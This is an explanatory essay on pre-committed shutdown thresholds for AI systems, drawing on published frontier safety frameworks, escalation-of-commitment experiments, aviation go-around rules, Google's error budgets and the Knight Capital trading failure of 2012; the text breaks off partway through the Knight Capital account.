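# Pre-committed shutdown thresholds for AI systems and their effect on organisational decisions

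## What a shutdown threshold is and why it is fixed in advance

A shutdown threshold is a criterion that an organisation sets in advance, committing itself to halt an AI system, or work on that system, once the criterion is met. Halting can mean pausing a training run, withholding a release, restricting internal use or switching off a system that customers already rely on. Developers of the most capable AI models publish such criteria in policies known as safety frameworks. The same kind of threshold also works on a much smaller scale, where its parts are easier to see.

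Suppose a retailer lets an AI agent issue refunds without human approval. Before launch, the managers agree that someone from the fraud team will check 200 of the day's refunds against company policy each evening. If more than six violate the policy, the engineer on duty switches the agent off that night without first calling the sales director. The agent stays off until the fraud team has found the cause and a corrected version has passed the same check on a thousand old cases.

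That rule has six elements: what the retailer measures (refunds that break policy), the limit (six in 200), who measures and how often, the action, who holds the decision right, and the restart condition. A decision right is the recognised authority to order, refuse or reverse a halt. A restart condition is what someone must show, and to whom, before halted work resumes.

The rule fails if any of these parts is missing. With no agreed measure, the sales director cites happy customers, the fraud team cites three alarming cases, and both are correct. With no limit, the fraud team produces a number every evening that nobody has to act on. This second problem is common in AI. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found many limits such as "meaningful uplift" (for example, extra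 help to someone building a weapon) that didn't specify how much uplift is meaningful. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their limits.

If nobody is assigned to measure on a schedule, a system can stay past its threshold for months. Seven of the twelve developers scored 10% or less on how often they would test. Naver, a South Korean company, did much better by promising a test every three months or whenever performance had risen sixfold. If the action is missing or optional, people have to meet to decide what to do once the threshold is crossed. In its framework, xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", so it would still have to decide whether to do so, just as it would without the rule. If it is unclear who has the authority to act, the duty engineer who sees seven bad refunds at eleven at night waits for somebody senior to answer the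 phone.

The restart condition is the easiest to forget. Without one, a halt either lasts until the pressure to resume is strong enough or has no visible end, which makes people hesitate to call it. For an AI model, the condition might be a measured standard for safeguards, such as fewer than 1% of attempts to trick the model into bypassing them succeeding. No developer in the assessment scored above 10% for providing such figures.

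### What the line measures

The retailer's rule is a behaviour trigger, a line defined by what a system has been seen doing. A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws unaided. A risk threshold is defined by how likely and how severe a harm may be before it is unacceptable.

Capability, behaviour and risk thresholds are crossed at different times and rely on different evidence. Testers can detect a dangerous capability before anyone has misused it, though a capable model may harm nobody if access to it is tightly restricted. A behaviour threshold requires something to have gone wrong already, if only on a small scale, but it is hard to dispute whether an agent took a specific action, such as issuing a refund. A risk threshold directly concerns the harm people care about, but somebody has to estimate that harm first. Regulators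 also set a cruder threshold based on the amount of computation that went into training a model, mostly to identify models that deserve closer examination.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe how risk and capability thresholds might be used together. Other industries use risk thresholds routinely. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from any one plant is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. When the paper was written, AI companies had only capability thresholds, with no clear account of how much risk those thresholds allowed.

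They recommend that a company state how much risk is too much, use that figure to help set its capability thresholds, and then base its decisions mainly on those thresholds. A risk model, which maps the paths from an AI model's abilities to harm, links the risk figure to the capability thresholds.

An example with invented numbers shows how a company can derive a capability threshold from a limit on risk. Suppose the company will accept an added chance of one in 10,000 per year that its model enables a biological attack. Suppose also that one group attempts such an attack every ten years, and that half of such groups would use the model. That makes 0.05 relevant attempts a year, so the model may raise each attempt's chance of success by at most 0.0001 / 0.05 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. The company then sets the capability threshold at the test result where the expected increase reaches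 that amount. If attempts actually happen once a year, the permitted increase is ten times smaller, and the company has very little data for judging which rate is right.

Koessler and colleagues do not want decisions to rest on risk thresholds alone, because risk is hard to estimate. There are few past incidents to learn from, little is known about how the models fail, and companies and governments each have only part of the relevant information. Evaluators can test what a model does with much less uncertainty. Choosing an acceptable level of risk is no easier than estimating it. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, limits in different industries and countries range from one in a million per year to one in a hundred billion per year.

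The argument for setting a risk threshold anyway is that a company without one still accepts some level of risk, but doesn't know how much. It may accidentally hold cyber capabilities to a far stricter standard than biological ones. It may also set limits that are too strict because it considered whether a capability could cause a catastrophe, but not how likely that was. Using risk thresholds to set the capability thresholds that guide decisions seems sound for now. However, a capability threshold derived from an unreliable risk estimate looks more reliable than the estimate itself, and the people who later apply it may never see how it was calculated.

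Whichever quantity a company chooses, the line belongs some way below the point of danger. Tests can under-read a model, because users later find better ways to draw out its abilities. Tests happen at intervals. Safeguards take time to build: the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, makes this point about weapons and advanced cyber risks in particular. If D is the dangerous level, e the largest likely under-reading, g the growth in capability per month, T the months between tests and S the months that safeguards need, the limit L should satisfy

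L ≤ D − e − g(T + S)

If the danger point on a test is 60, the error is 5, scores grow by 3 points a month, tests run every three months and safeguards take four months to build, the threshold is 34. (These numbers are again invented.) Halting training at the threshold removes most of the growth that would occur while the safeguards are being built, which is one practical reason to require a halt instead of letting training continue during that time. A lower threshold produces more false alarms, meaning halts when the danger is absent, and people who have been through several will want to raise it.

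### The case for deciding early, and against

Most frameworks use some version of an if-then commitment, a promise that if a stated condition holds, a stated action will follow. A company could instead wait for the evidence and then use its best judgment. The argument for committing first runs roughly as follows:

1. People judge the same evidence differently once they have spent money on a project, promised a date or watched a rival pull ahead.
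2. These pressures are weaker before the evidence arrives, when nobody knows whose project the line will stop.
3. A line agreed at that earlier time replaces "is this safe?" with "has this been met?", a narrower question that a measurement can settle.
4. Anyone who wants to stop can then point to a rule that the organisation has already accepted, and does not have to win the whole argument about danger on the day.

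If all of that is true, an organisation with a threshold will halt in more of the cases where its decision-makers, thinking earlier and more calmly, would have wanted it to.

Experiments on escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one is responsible for starting it, support the claim about sunk costs. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that companies have strong incentives to decide, after estimating a risk, that it is acceptable, and that setting a limit beforehand makes this harder.

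The claim that the pressures are weaker beforehand is less certain for AI companies. They were already racing one another when they wrote their first frameworks. The staff who draft a threshold also often know roughly what the next model will be able to do, so they can set the threshold at a level that models will not reach for a while.

Whether a model has crossed a threshold is a narrower question than whether to shut it down, but it is easier to answer only if the threshold is worded precisely. If the threshold is "a severe level of risk", people will still argue about what counts as severe. A precise threshold shifts the pressure from the decision to the measurement. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that under risk thresholds, a company that can no longer argue about what is acceptable has more reason to produce a low estimate. They suggest outside assessors, or separate assessors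 for each step on the path to harm, so that no single person controls the estimate.

In principle, a shutdown threshold shifts the burden of proof once its condition is met. Without a rule, an engineer who wants to stop has to show that the system is dangerous, whereas under a rule whose condition holds, a manager who wants to continue has to explain why it should not apply this time. Outsiders have little direct evidence on whether this changes what people inside AI companies do. The Frontier Model Forum holds that without predefined thresholds, decisions about safety measures may become "more ad hoc", with the trade-offs harder to weigh. This is plausible, but the forum's brief contains no case of a decision that went better because of a threshold, and the forum's members are the companies whose thresholds it describes.

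Three objections to early commitment have stood since the beginning, and none has gone away.

The threshold may be set in the wrong place. If it is too low, the company halts unnecessarily. Setting it too high is worse because the error is harder to notice. People feel safe while the system stays below the threshold, and saying "the threshold has not been met" can end a discussion that should have continued. Stelling and colleagues found no developer that had shown in advance that its thresholds and the matching safeguards would together keep risk below the level it was willing to tolerate.

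A threshold fixed in advance covers only the situations its drafters imagined, and AI models keep acquiring abilities that nobody listed. Nine of the twelve developers scored zero for any commitment to look for kinds of risk outside their existing categories, and the other three scored 10% or less. A threshold should therefore add a reason to stop without removing anyone's discretion to stop for other reasons, though a company under pressure may still treat the listed thresholds as the only reasons to stop.

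The people who set a threshold can also change it. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final framework of August no longer included them. Google DeepMind's framework once tied a threshold to AI research running at, for example, twice the pace of 2020–2024, but the next version changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026, with a long public explanation. Some companies have also written exceptions into their policies. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor developed the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards.

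This last objection is the strongest of the three, but the commitment still has some value. People are more likely to notice and question a change to a published rule than a quiet decision to carry on. However, a company faces few consequences for changing the rule if it publishes no reasons and no record of the changes. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI and Google DeepMind gave no clear justification for their changes.

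### Who holds the power to stop

Even a precise threshold needs someone or something to act on it. The candidates differ mainly in how fast they can act and how much they could lose by acting. The speeds below are order-of-magnitude guesses.

| Holder of the power to stop | Likely speed | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An automatic mechanism | Seconds | Reacts only to what someone programmed it to measure |
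| A duty responder | Minutes, at any hour | Often junior to the people whose work stops |
| A named officer | Hours to days | Owes the post and its budget to the chief executive |
| The chief executive | Hours to days | Answers for the revenue and the deadline as well |
| The board | Days to weeks | Depends on what management chooses to report |
| Any employee | Immediate | Needs protection from retaliation, and sees only part of the work |
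| An outside body | Weeks, unless it has staff on site | Needs access and legal power |

In other industries, the power of any employee to halt a job they believe is unsafe is called stop-work authority. A whistleblowing channel lets employees raise an alarm but leaves the decision to halt to someone else. Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, both promised staff a channel of this kind, through which they could anonymously report breaches of the framework.

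The AI frameworks give this power to senior executives or the board. OpenAI's leadership is responsible for all final decisions, including whether to accept remaining risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but leadership can decide without it. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision together. Naver leaves the final decision to its board or a risk committee. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company that crosses a risk threshold could be required to notify its board or a regulator, which might then have a veto.

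The right to stop an AI system and the right to restart it can belong to different people. The retailer's engineer can switch the agent off alone but cannot switch it back on. This split makes a shutdown easy to order and slow to reverse. If the sales director could restart the agent the next morning, the shutdown would last only about nine hours.

### From the first proposals to the frameworks in force

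AI companies adopted the idea in 2023 as "responsible scaling", which means developing more capable models only as fast as the safeguards for them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September of that year. In October the British government recommended that companies use risk thresholds as part of "responsible capability scaling". OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework before the end of the year, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. All three companies defined their thresholds by what a model can do.

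At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company can define its thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or another metric. More companies signed later. Twelve have published frameworks. When Stelling and colleagues counted, six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed nor published. By February 2025, capability thresholds were the most common type in the frameworks, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Lawmakers in the European Union and California have since built requirements around these frameworks.

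Stelling and colleagues, writing for the research organisation SaferAI, examined what the twelve frameworks commit companies to do. They scored each company from 0% (no mention) to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher scored governance, another scored the other three areas, and two more reviewed all the scores. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

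For full marks on the criterion about halting, a company had to promise to pause development or deployment whenever it could not show that the required safeguards were in place. It also had to describe how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable and how it would withdraw a model already in use.

| Score for putting development on hold | Developers |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI |
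| 25% | G42, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic |
| 10% | Google DeepMind, Naver |
| 0% | Cohere |

The four leaders fell short for different reasons. OpenAI promised to halt further development at its highest capability level but did not address withdrawing a deployed model. Anthropic committed to pausing training of more capable models but used weaker language about deployment. Meta's promise was clear, but it applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it might not apply if a rival had an equally dangerous model. xAI received the same 50% for a promise hedged with "may", which seems inconsistent with how the assessors treated such wording elsewhere.

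Ten of the twelve companies scored 50% or more on another criterion, which is whether the company has a defined procedure for deciding whether to go ahead. Developers have been much more willing to write down how they will decide than to commit in advance to a particular decision.

The scores have limits, most of which the assessors acknowledge. They cover public documents rather than conduct, so a company with strict private rules and a thin public text scores badly. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework. The hold criterion makes up only about 3% of the overall score, so a company's overall rank is a very poor guide to its willingness to stop. Anthropic's 50% is for the policy it replaced in February 2026.

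All twelve companies set their own thresholds. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a joint project of researchers in Oxford and at the OECD, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts who should set them. They invited 379 people from universities, governments, business and civil society in autumn 2024, and 166 took part, rating 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds averaged −1.43, the lowest of all 98. Letting companies set them for now and governments later averaged −1.03, governments alone −0.42, and governments and companies together −0.03. Of these options, experts on average supported only panels that also include academics, civil society and affected people, at 1.08.

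The experts were less supportive of the halt itself. Using capability thresholds to decide whether to pause development averaged 0.50, with some of the widest disagreement in the survey. The average rose to 0.83 when the statement specified that the company could not put adequate safeguards in place, and to 1.27 for "red lines", which Schuett and colleagues defined as capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Support was mild, at 0.56, for using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues propose.

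These averages come from volunteers, many of them in the OECD's network of experts, and Schuett and colleagues warn that a questionnaire about thresholds may lead respondents to think thresholds are desirable. Still, current practice is far from −1.43. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on whether they had consulted the public or a regulator about how much risk to accept. Eleven scored zero, and Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning research and information from industry forums.

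## Do people stop at a limit they set beforehand? Management experiments and unstable landings

The case for fixing a threshold early assumes that people will stop when they reach it. Management researchers have tested this since the 1970s by asking students and executives whether to keep putting money into a failing project. Airlines provide a field test because they give pilots written criteria for abandoning a landing, and flight recorders show how often pilots comply.

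### The original experiment and its replications

Research on escalation of commitment goes back to *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976). Staw had 240 business school students play an executive dividing up a company's research money. Half chose which of two divisions should receive 10 million dollars, and the other half learned that somebody else had chosen. Each student then read that the chosen division had since done well or badly, and split another 20 million dollars between the two divisions.

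Students whose own choice had gone badly gave that division about 13 million dollars on average. The averages in the other three groups were between roughly 8 and 9.5 million. Bad results made people invest more, but mostly when they had made the choice themselves. The usual explanation is self-justification, since a manager who cuts off a project they started is admitting that they shouldn't have started it.

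But these sums don't show that anyone made a mistake, because a struggling division may need more research money than a healthy one. In *Stuck in the Past*, Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) agree with earlier critics that most escalation experiments never told participants what continuing would cost or earn.

The result has not replicated well either. Białek and colleagues repeated Staw's experiment in 2021 with 365 participants and found no escalation. Participants put more money into whichever project looked more promising. In 2022, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt asked whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation and got mixed results. In *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), an experiment with 257 undergraduates, responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but neither was necessary for it.

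The idea that people judge evidence differently once a project is theirs is therefore less certain than its popularity suggests. Later experiments that gave participants an explicit comparison between stopping and continuing are better evidence, and some also tested preset limits.

### Rules people choose and rules they receive

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways to discourage people from investing more in a failing choice. Participants chose a product to support, heard that it was doing badly and decided how much more to invest in it. Some had set minimum results in advance, below which they would change course. Others knew that their superiors would judge them on how they made the decision rather than on its outcome. Still others had reason to see a bad result as less threatening. Each of these measures reduced further investment in the failing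 product.

In 2021 Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tried to replicate the accountability part of *Deescalation strategies* but could not reproduce the original effects, even with materials as close to the original as they could make them. A replication atlas kept by FORRT, an open-science group, lists no attempt to repeat the minimum-targets part.

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, found a less encouraging result in controlled experiments where senior executives decided whether to withdraw a failing new product. All 20 academic experts who saw the financial information chose to withdraw it, as did 27 of the 41 executives in the control condition. Across the study's other conditions, between 45% and 100% of executives kept the product going.

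The experiments compared five decision aids. Better information did little to reduce the bias, even when it described how uncertain the market was and what else the company could do with the money. A stopping rule that executives wrote themselves at launch also did little. A ready-made rule worked much better, and bringing in a new person to decide worked slightly better still. None of the aids removed the bias completely.

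The two studies disagree about self-chosen limits. The executives' result deserves more weight because the participants were closer to the people who run companies and their task had a defensible right answer. Biyalogorsky and colleagues report that some of the executives ignored the stopping rule they had stated. This may be because people who write a rule remember why they chose the number and can easily think of a reason why it no longer applies, whereas overriding somebody else's rule means disagreeing with that person.

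Few companies seem to use either kind. When Sarangee and colleagues studied product development teams in 2014, no team reported using a stopping rule to limit escalation.

### Why managers carry on

Biyalogorsky and colleagues studied whether managers persist because they made the first decision or because they still believe in the project. They gave 142 MBA students and mid-level managers a case about a valve manufacturer considering a $2.5 million investment in a new product. Some participants made the launch decision themselves, with a fast track to senior management if the product succeeded. The rest only gave their boss an anonymous opinion and then, in the story, spent two years on another project.

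Everyone then received new figures. Market share was well below forecast because of a production problem that nobody could correct, although the market was growing faster than expected. Selling the equipment was worth more than continuing, and participants could see both values. The researchers excluded 12 people who had not launched or would not have. Of the remaining 130, 68 (52%) continued.

Participants who had decided to launch the product continued more often, but this effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for how promising each participant still thought the product was. People in the less involved group who had formed a good opinion of the product at the start behaved the same way as those who had launched it.

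To see where the surviving optimism came from, the researchers modelled a manager's later belief in the project as

B₂ = γ₁N + γ₂B₁ + γ₃Σw<sub>k</sub>F<sub>k</sub>

B₁ is the manager's overall belief at launch and N is the new information. Each F<sub>k</sub> is an updated belief about one factor, such as market share, and w<sub>k</sub> is the weight the manager gives it. A manager can reach B₂ by adjusting the old overall belief for the news or by adding up the weighted, updated factors. Both methods use the same information, so a consistent manager who has used one should gain nothing from the other. But γ₂ was 0.25 and γ₃ was 0.22, both clearly different from zero, so managers in effect counted their early optimism twice.

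Participants also changed their minds about which factors mattered. They had read in the case that market share accounted for 70% of the product's financial success and market growth for only 8%. Afterwards, they tended to give less weight to a factor that had fallen short of their expectations and more to one that had exceeded them. They therefore tended to discount a disappointing market share when it should have led them to end the project.

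This is a reason to fix the measure in advance as well as the limit. If a company has agreed that one test decides the matter, its managers cannot quietly switch to a different test on which the system did better, though they can still ignore the rule altogether.

### Just short of the minimum

A preset limit can also make people more willing to continue. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) gave 128 MBA students a version of the same valve case. Some learned that the product's market share had to be at least 25%, while the others received no minimum. Everyone then read that the share had fallen to 23.75% after two years. In a second experiment with 129 students, the minimum was 10%, the actual share was 9.5%, and the instructions were explicit that the project should end if the share fell below the minimum.

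| Who decided, and the minimum | Continued with a minimum | Continued without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible for the launch, 25% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| New to the project, 25% | 68.8% | 35.5% |
| Responsible for the launch, 10% | 65% | 60% |
| New to the project, 10% | 56% | 25% |

The minimum made little difference to students who were responsible for the launch, most of whom continued with or without it. Among newcomers, it roughly doubled the share who continued. A logistic regression across both experiments gave a coefficient of 0.903 for having a rule, so the odds of continuing were about 2.5 times as high with a rule (e^0.903 ≈ 2.47). Being responsible for the launch had almost exactly the same effect.

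Liang attributes this to the minimum turning into a target. Students without a minimum compared 23.75% with the company's larger ambitions and saw a failure, while those given one saw a product 1.25 percentage points away from success and rated the same performance as less negative. In 2000, Keil, Mann and Rai noticed a related pattern in software projects, where finishing the project tended to replace making money as the goal.

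The evidence is limited because the students spent about half an hour on an invented company and the experiments tested only near misses, not results that fell far short. The percentages in the second experiment also imply 94 participants, although 121 should have remained after the exclusions Liang describes. Even so, more than half of the students who had read that the project should end below 10% continued it at 9.5%, so a termination rule evidently needs someone who will enforce it when the margin is small.

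### Giving the decision to someone else

If managers persist because of what they already believe, replacing them will help only if the replacement believes something different. Biyalogorsky and colleagues therefore recommend giving the decision to someone with no prior beliefs about the project. That rules out a colleague who sat in on the launch meetings and came away impressed, even one with no formal responsibility for the product.

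Studies of working organisations support the same conclusion, but weakly. In a 1989 test in a functioning organisation, Barton, Duchon and Dunegan found conditional support for separating responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones. They found no support for reducing the risk attached to failure, although making bad results less threatening had been one of the measures that worked for Simonson and Staw. In commercial lending, McNamara, Moon and Bromiley found in 2002 that changing the decision-maker reduced escalation but did not eliminate it.

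Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, question the advice to change the decision maker when a project is a real option, meaning an early investment that lets the investor reassess before committing more. An AI developer that releases a model to a few testers before deciding on a wider launch is in roughly this position. Clinical trials go further than any of these management studies by giving the data to an independent committee.

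A newcomer who takes over the decision knows less about the system, and the experiments hardly measure this drawback. It scarcely matters in a case that fits on a few pages, but someone judging whether a strange test result is a real danger or a fault in the test may need to know what the original team knows.

### The landing that should have been abandoned

Airline pilots have much clearer limits than the managers in these experiments. The Flight Safety Foundation publishes criteria for a stable approach, which many airlines have adapted. The long-standing version requires the aircraft to be on the right path with its wheels and flaps set for landing, flying no slower than its reference landing speed and no more than 20 knots faster, and descending at no more than 1,000 feet per minute. The aircraft must meet all the criteria by 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud, or by 500 feet in clear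 weather. Otherwise the crew must go around, which means applying power, climbing away and trying again.

This rule meets nearly all the requirements for a threshold given in the first section. Airlines define the measure and the limit, the crew checks at a fixed height, and either pilot can usually call for the go-around. The rule is also imposed on the pilots rather than written by them, and imposed limits worked better with executives.

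Crews nevertheless rarely comply. The Flight Safety Foundation estimated in its Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project (final report 2017) that 3.5 to 4% of approaches were unstable and that crews went around in only about 3% of those. At the 4% rate, a million approaches would include 40,000 unstable ones, and crews would land from 38,800 of them.

The project surveyed more than 2,000 pilots about unstable approaches they had flown. Compared with pilots who abandoned the landing, those who continued reported seeing less risk and talking less with the other pilot about the approach. Many also thought the criteria were unrealistic for everyday flying. Managers often did not know how common the breaches were, and many airlines did little to follow them up. Pilots who landed safely have a motive to remember the risk as small, so their accounts are better evidence of how they see the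 rule than of what they were thinking at 500 feet.

Their reluctance is understandable, because a go-around is an unfamiliar manoeuvre close to the ground. The foundation's researchers found that about one in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding a limit on the aircraft's performance. A pilot who is slightly fast at 500 feet, with a long dry runway ahead, may correctly judge that landing is safer this time.

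Pilots who continue an unstable approach nearly always land safely, so they learn from experience to expect a safe landing. Suppose two approaches in every million end in a landing accident, and every such accident follows an unstable approach. The chance of an accident after continuing an unstable approach would still be only about one in 19,000. Hardly any pilot would ever experience an accident that following the rule would have prevented, however many accidents full compliance would prevent across the industry.

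Pilots' own experience would be a poor guide to the danger of landing from an unstable approach, even if that danger were much greater. A short-haul pilot who flies 250 approaches a year would have about ten unstable ones, or 200 in twenty years. If landing from each carried a one-in-1,000 chance of an accident, a risk no airline would accept, the pilot would still have about an 82% chance (0.999^200) of landing safely from all 200, so most such pilots would retire convinced that the criteria for a stable approach were too strict.

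The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this drift the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design did not allow for any such damage, but each shuttle came home, which made the next exception easier to justify. Engineers and managers gradually came to regard a certain amount of damage as acceptable without ever having to decide to ignore the limit.

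The Flight Safety Foundation recommended changing the rule as well as enforcing it. It proposed one height by which an approach should be stable and a lower one, around 300 feet, at which an unstable aircraft must go around. Crews would announce the state of the approach at set heights, and airlines would monitor breaches and respond to them. The lower final limit gives pilots time to correct small errors, so there are fewer false alarms and any remaining breach is more serious.

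Relaxing a limit because people ignore it could also be a form of officially approved drift. If flight data and simulator trials show that crews who stabilise by 300 feet land as safely as those who stabilise earlier, the old limit was stricter than necessary. But an airline whose main evidence is that crews dislike the old limit has only stopped counting the same approaches as violations.

### Carrying the results over to AI companies

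Stelling and colleagues found that AI developers write their own thresholds, as the executives in Boulding, Morgan and Staelin's experiments did. Self-written rules did little to make those executives stop. Engineers at an AI company, however, are given the framework by their superiors and would have to defy them to break it. The experiments therefore suggest that staff would comply better than the leaders who can rewrite the policy. This is an inference from role-played product launches, though, and nobody has tested it inside an AI company.

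Managers may find it harder to stop a project when the product is novel. In *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, Schmidt and Calantone gave managers market-share and profit objectives at the start, then asked them at each stage whether to continue. Managers were highly committed to innovative projects, which often led them to keep investing in ones that were failing. Frontier AI models are highly innovative products, and their developers tend to have strong beliefs about a model's promise long before they test it.

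Other differences make any prediction uncertain. A participant in an experiment decides alone about imaginary money, whereas a decision to halt a training run may involve researchers, lawyers, a chief executive and a board. With more people involved, someone may be more likely to object, or they may all share the optimism behind the project. Breaking a published promise could also be embarrassing, a pressure that participants with a private rule for a fictional valve company did not face.

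The airline figures are hard to apply to AI companies for other reasons too. A go-around uses some fuel and takes perhaps a quarter of an hour, while halting a large training run can waste weeks of expensive computing time. That difference suggests AI companies would comply even less often than pilots. But a crew has seconds to decide, while a company usually has days and can ask for another test. A company may also face a capability threshold only once or twice a year, which is too rarely for harmless breaches to become routine as they have among pilots.

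Behaviour triggers on deployed systems are more like the pilots' situation because staff check them constantly and most breaches do little visible harm. If the retailer's engineer leaves the refund agent running after a night with seven violations, one over the limit, and no customer or manager complains, eight violations will look less alarming the following week.

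## Limits expressed as numbers: online services, automated trading and clinical trials

A numerical limit, such as six bad refunds in 200, leaves little room to argue about whether a system has reached it, but somebody still has to act. At Google, for example, engineers freeze new releases when failed requests to a service exceed a set limit. At the brokerage Knight Capital, a trading account had a dollar limit, but no person or program was responsible for stopping trading when the account reached it. In a large American hormone trial, an independent committee compared the results with a preset boundary and advised the government institute that funded the study.

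### Google's error budgets

Changes to software cause most outages, including roughly 70% of those at Google, according to *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018). Google judges its product developers largely on how quickly they release new features, and its site reliability engineers, who keep the services running, on how rarely those services fail. They also have different information, since developers know how much work a release took and reliability engineers know how well the service is running. Google's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of its handbook on running online services, describes the conflict that usually follows. Developers want to launch anything at any time and reliability engineers want never to change anything again, but neither group can decently admit this, so they argue about the risk of each release instead.

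An error budget gives them a number to use in that argument. The product managers first set a service level objective, which is the share of requests the service should handle successfully over a given period. The error budget is the share that may fail:

error budget = 1 − service level objective

If the objective is 99.9% and the service receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks, the budget is 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 failed requests. With evenly spread traffic, a complete outage of about 40 minutes would use up the budget. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, a later chapter of the handbook, an automatic monitoring system counts the failures, so neither side does the counting.

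Thurgood's policy is a template written for an invented mobile game. When failures over the preceding four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts all changes and releases, except security fixes and repairs to the most urgent class of bug, until the service is back within its objective. Players can still use the game, because the halt applies only to new versions.

A second set of rules covers the developers' work during the freeze. They must work on reliability if their own bug or mistake used up the budget. They may continue building features if the cause was a company-wide network fault or a service run by another team that has frozen its own releases. As written, these exceptions let the developers write new code but not release it. Even before the budget runs out, if one incident uses more than 20% of it (200 failures in the example), the team must investigate and commit to at least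 one top-priority fix. Anyone who disputes the calculation or the required action can appeal to the chief technology officer, whose decision is final.

Roth (2015), in *(Un)Reliability Budgets*, describes how the budget changed arguments over releases at Google, where he had been a reliability engineer for over a decade. Reliability engineers no longer had to make a subjective judgment about each release, and could justify a refusal by pointing to a measure that the developers had "already agreed to and cannot argue with". When the budget was nearly used up, developers themselves would ask for more testing, because another failure would delay their own launch.

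Supporters of shutdown thresholds hope for a similar effect on the burden of proof. But Roth is describing his own profession's method, and he gives no figures for how often Google froze releases or how often a manager pushed one through anyway. *Embracing Risk* adds in brackets that the developers police themselves only if the reliability team actually has the authority to stop launches.

The freeze is negotiable in the worst cases. Because the policy counts errors over the previous four weeks, one 40-minute outage could block releases for the next four. Google Cloud (2018) concedes that a month-long freeze "may not be acceptable" and advises teams at least to slow their releases drastically. This is sensible for a business, but it means that teams are most likely to relax the rule after the biggest failures. A team that expects this can write the milder response into the policy beforehand.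 In *Applying the Escalation Policy*, Tipton and Bramley (2018) worked through hypothetical outages to see what a written policy would require, using a service that already lost half its error budget to background errors. Such an exercise lets a team find out before a real outage that it would never accept a month-long freeze.

A team can also change the objective. *Embracing Risk* says that developers who are struggling to launch features may choose to loosen it, which enlarges the error budget. This may well be right for a game, since players might happily accept twice as many failed requests in return for new features. Google also does not want its services to be much more reliable than promised, and Roth treats a large surplus in the budget as a sign that the team is taking too few risks. Teams are therefore meant to use up their error budgets, and copying this into a safety threshold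 would be a mistake wherever the failures injure people.

Another weakness of the count is that it treats every failed request equally. *Embracing Risk* compares a contacts app that fails to load profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to somebody else. In the second case, Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down while engineers investigate. A single leak would use only a thousandth of the budget in Thurgood's example, so a service needs a separate trigger for rare, serious failures. An AI model needs one too, because it may answer millions of harmless questions and one very dangerous one.

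### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Google's engineers have days to argue about a freeze, but Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, had 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, describes what happened in its order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

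The system at fault was an order router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller pieces and sends them to the market. It was ordinary software that followed fixed instructions, and the accident did not involve AI.

The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter originally stopped this function once it had bought or sold enough shares to fill the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight's procedures didn't require a second person to check the installation, and nobody did. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on, so when customers' orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, Power Peg started without its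 counter.

The router turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders to the market. These produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. By the time Knight stopped the router, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

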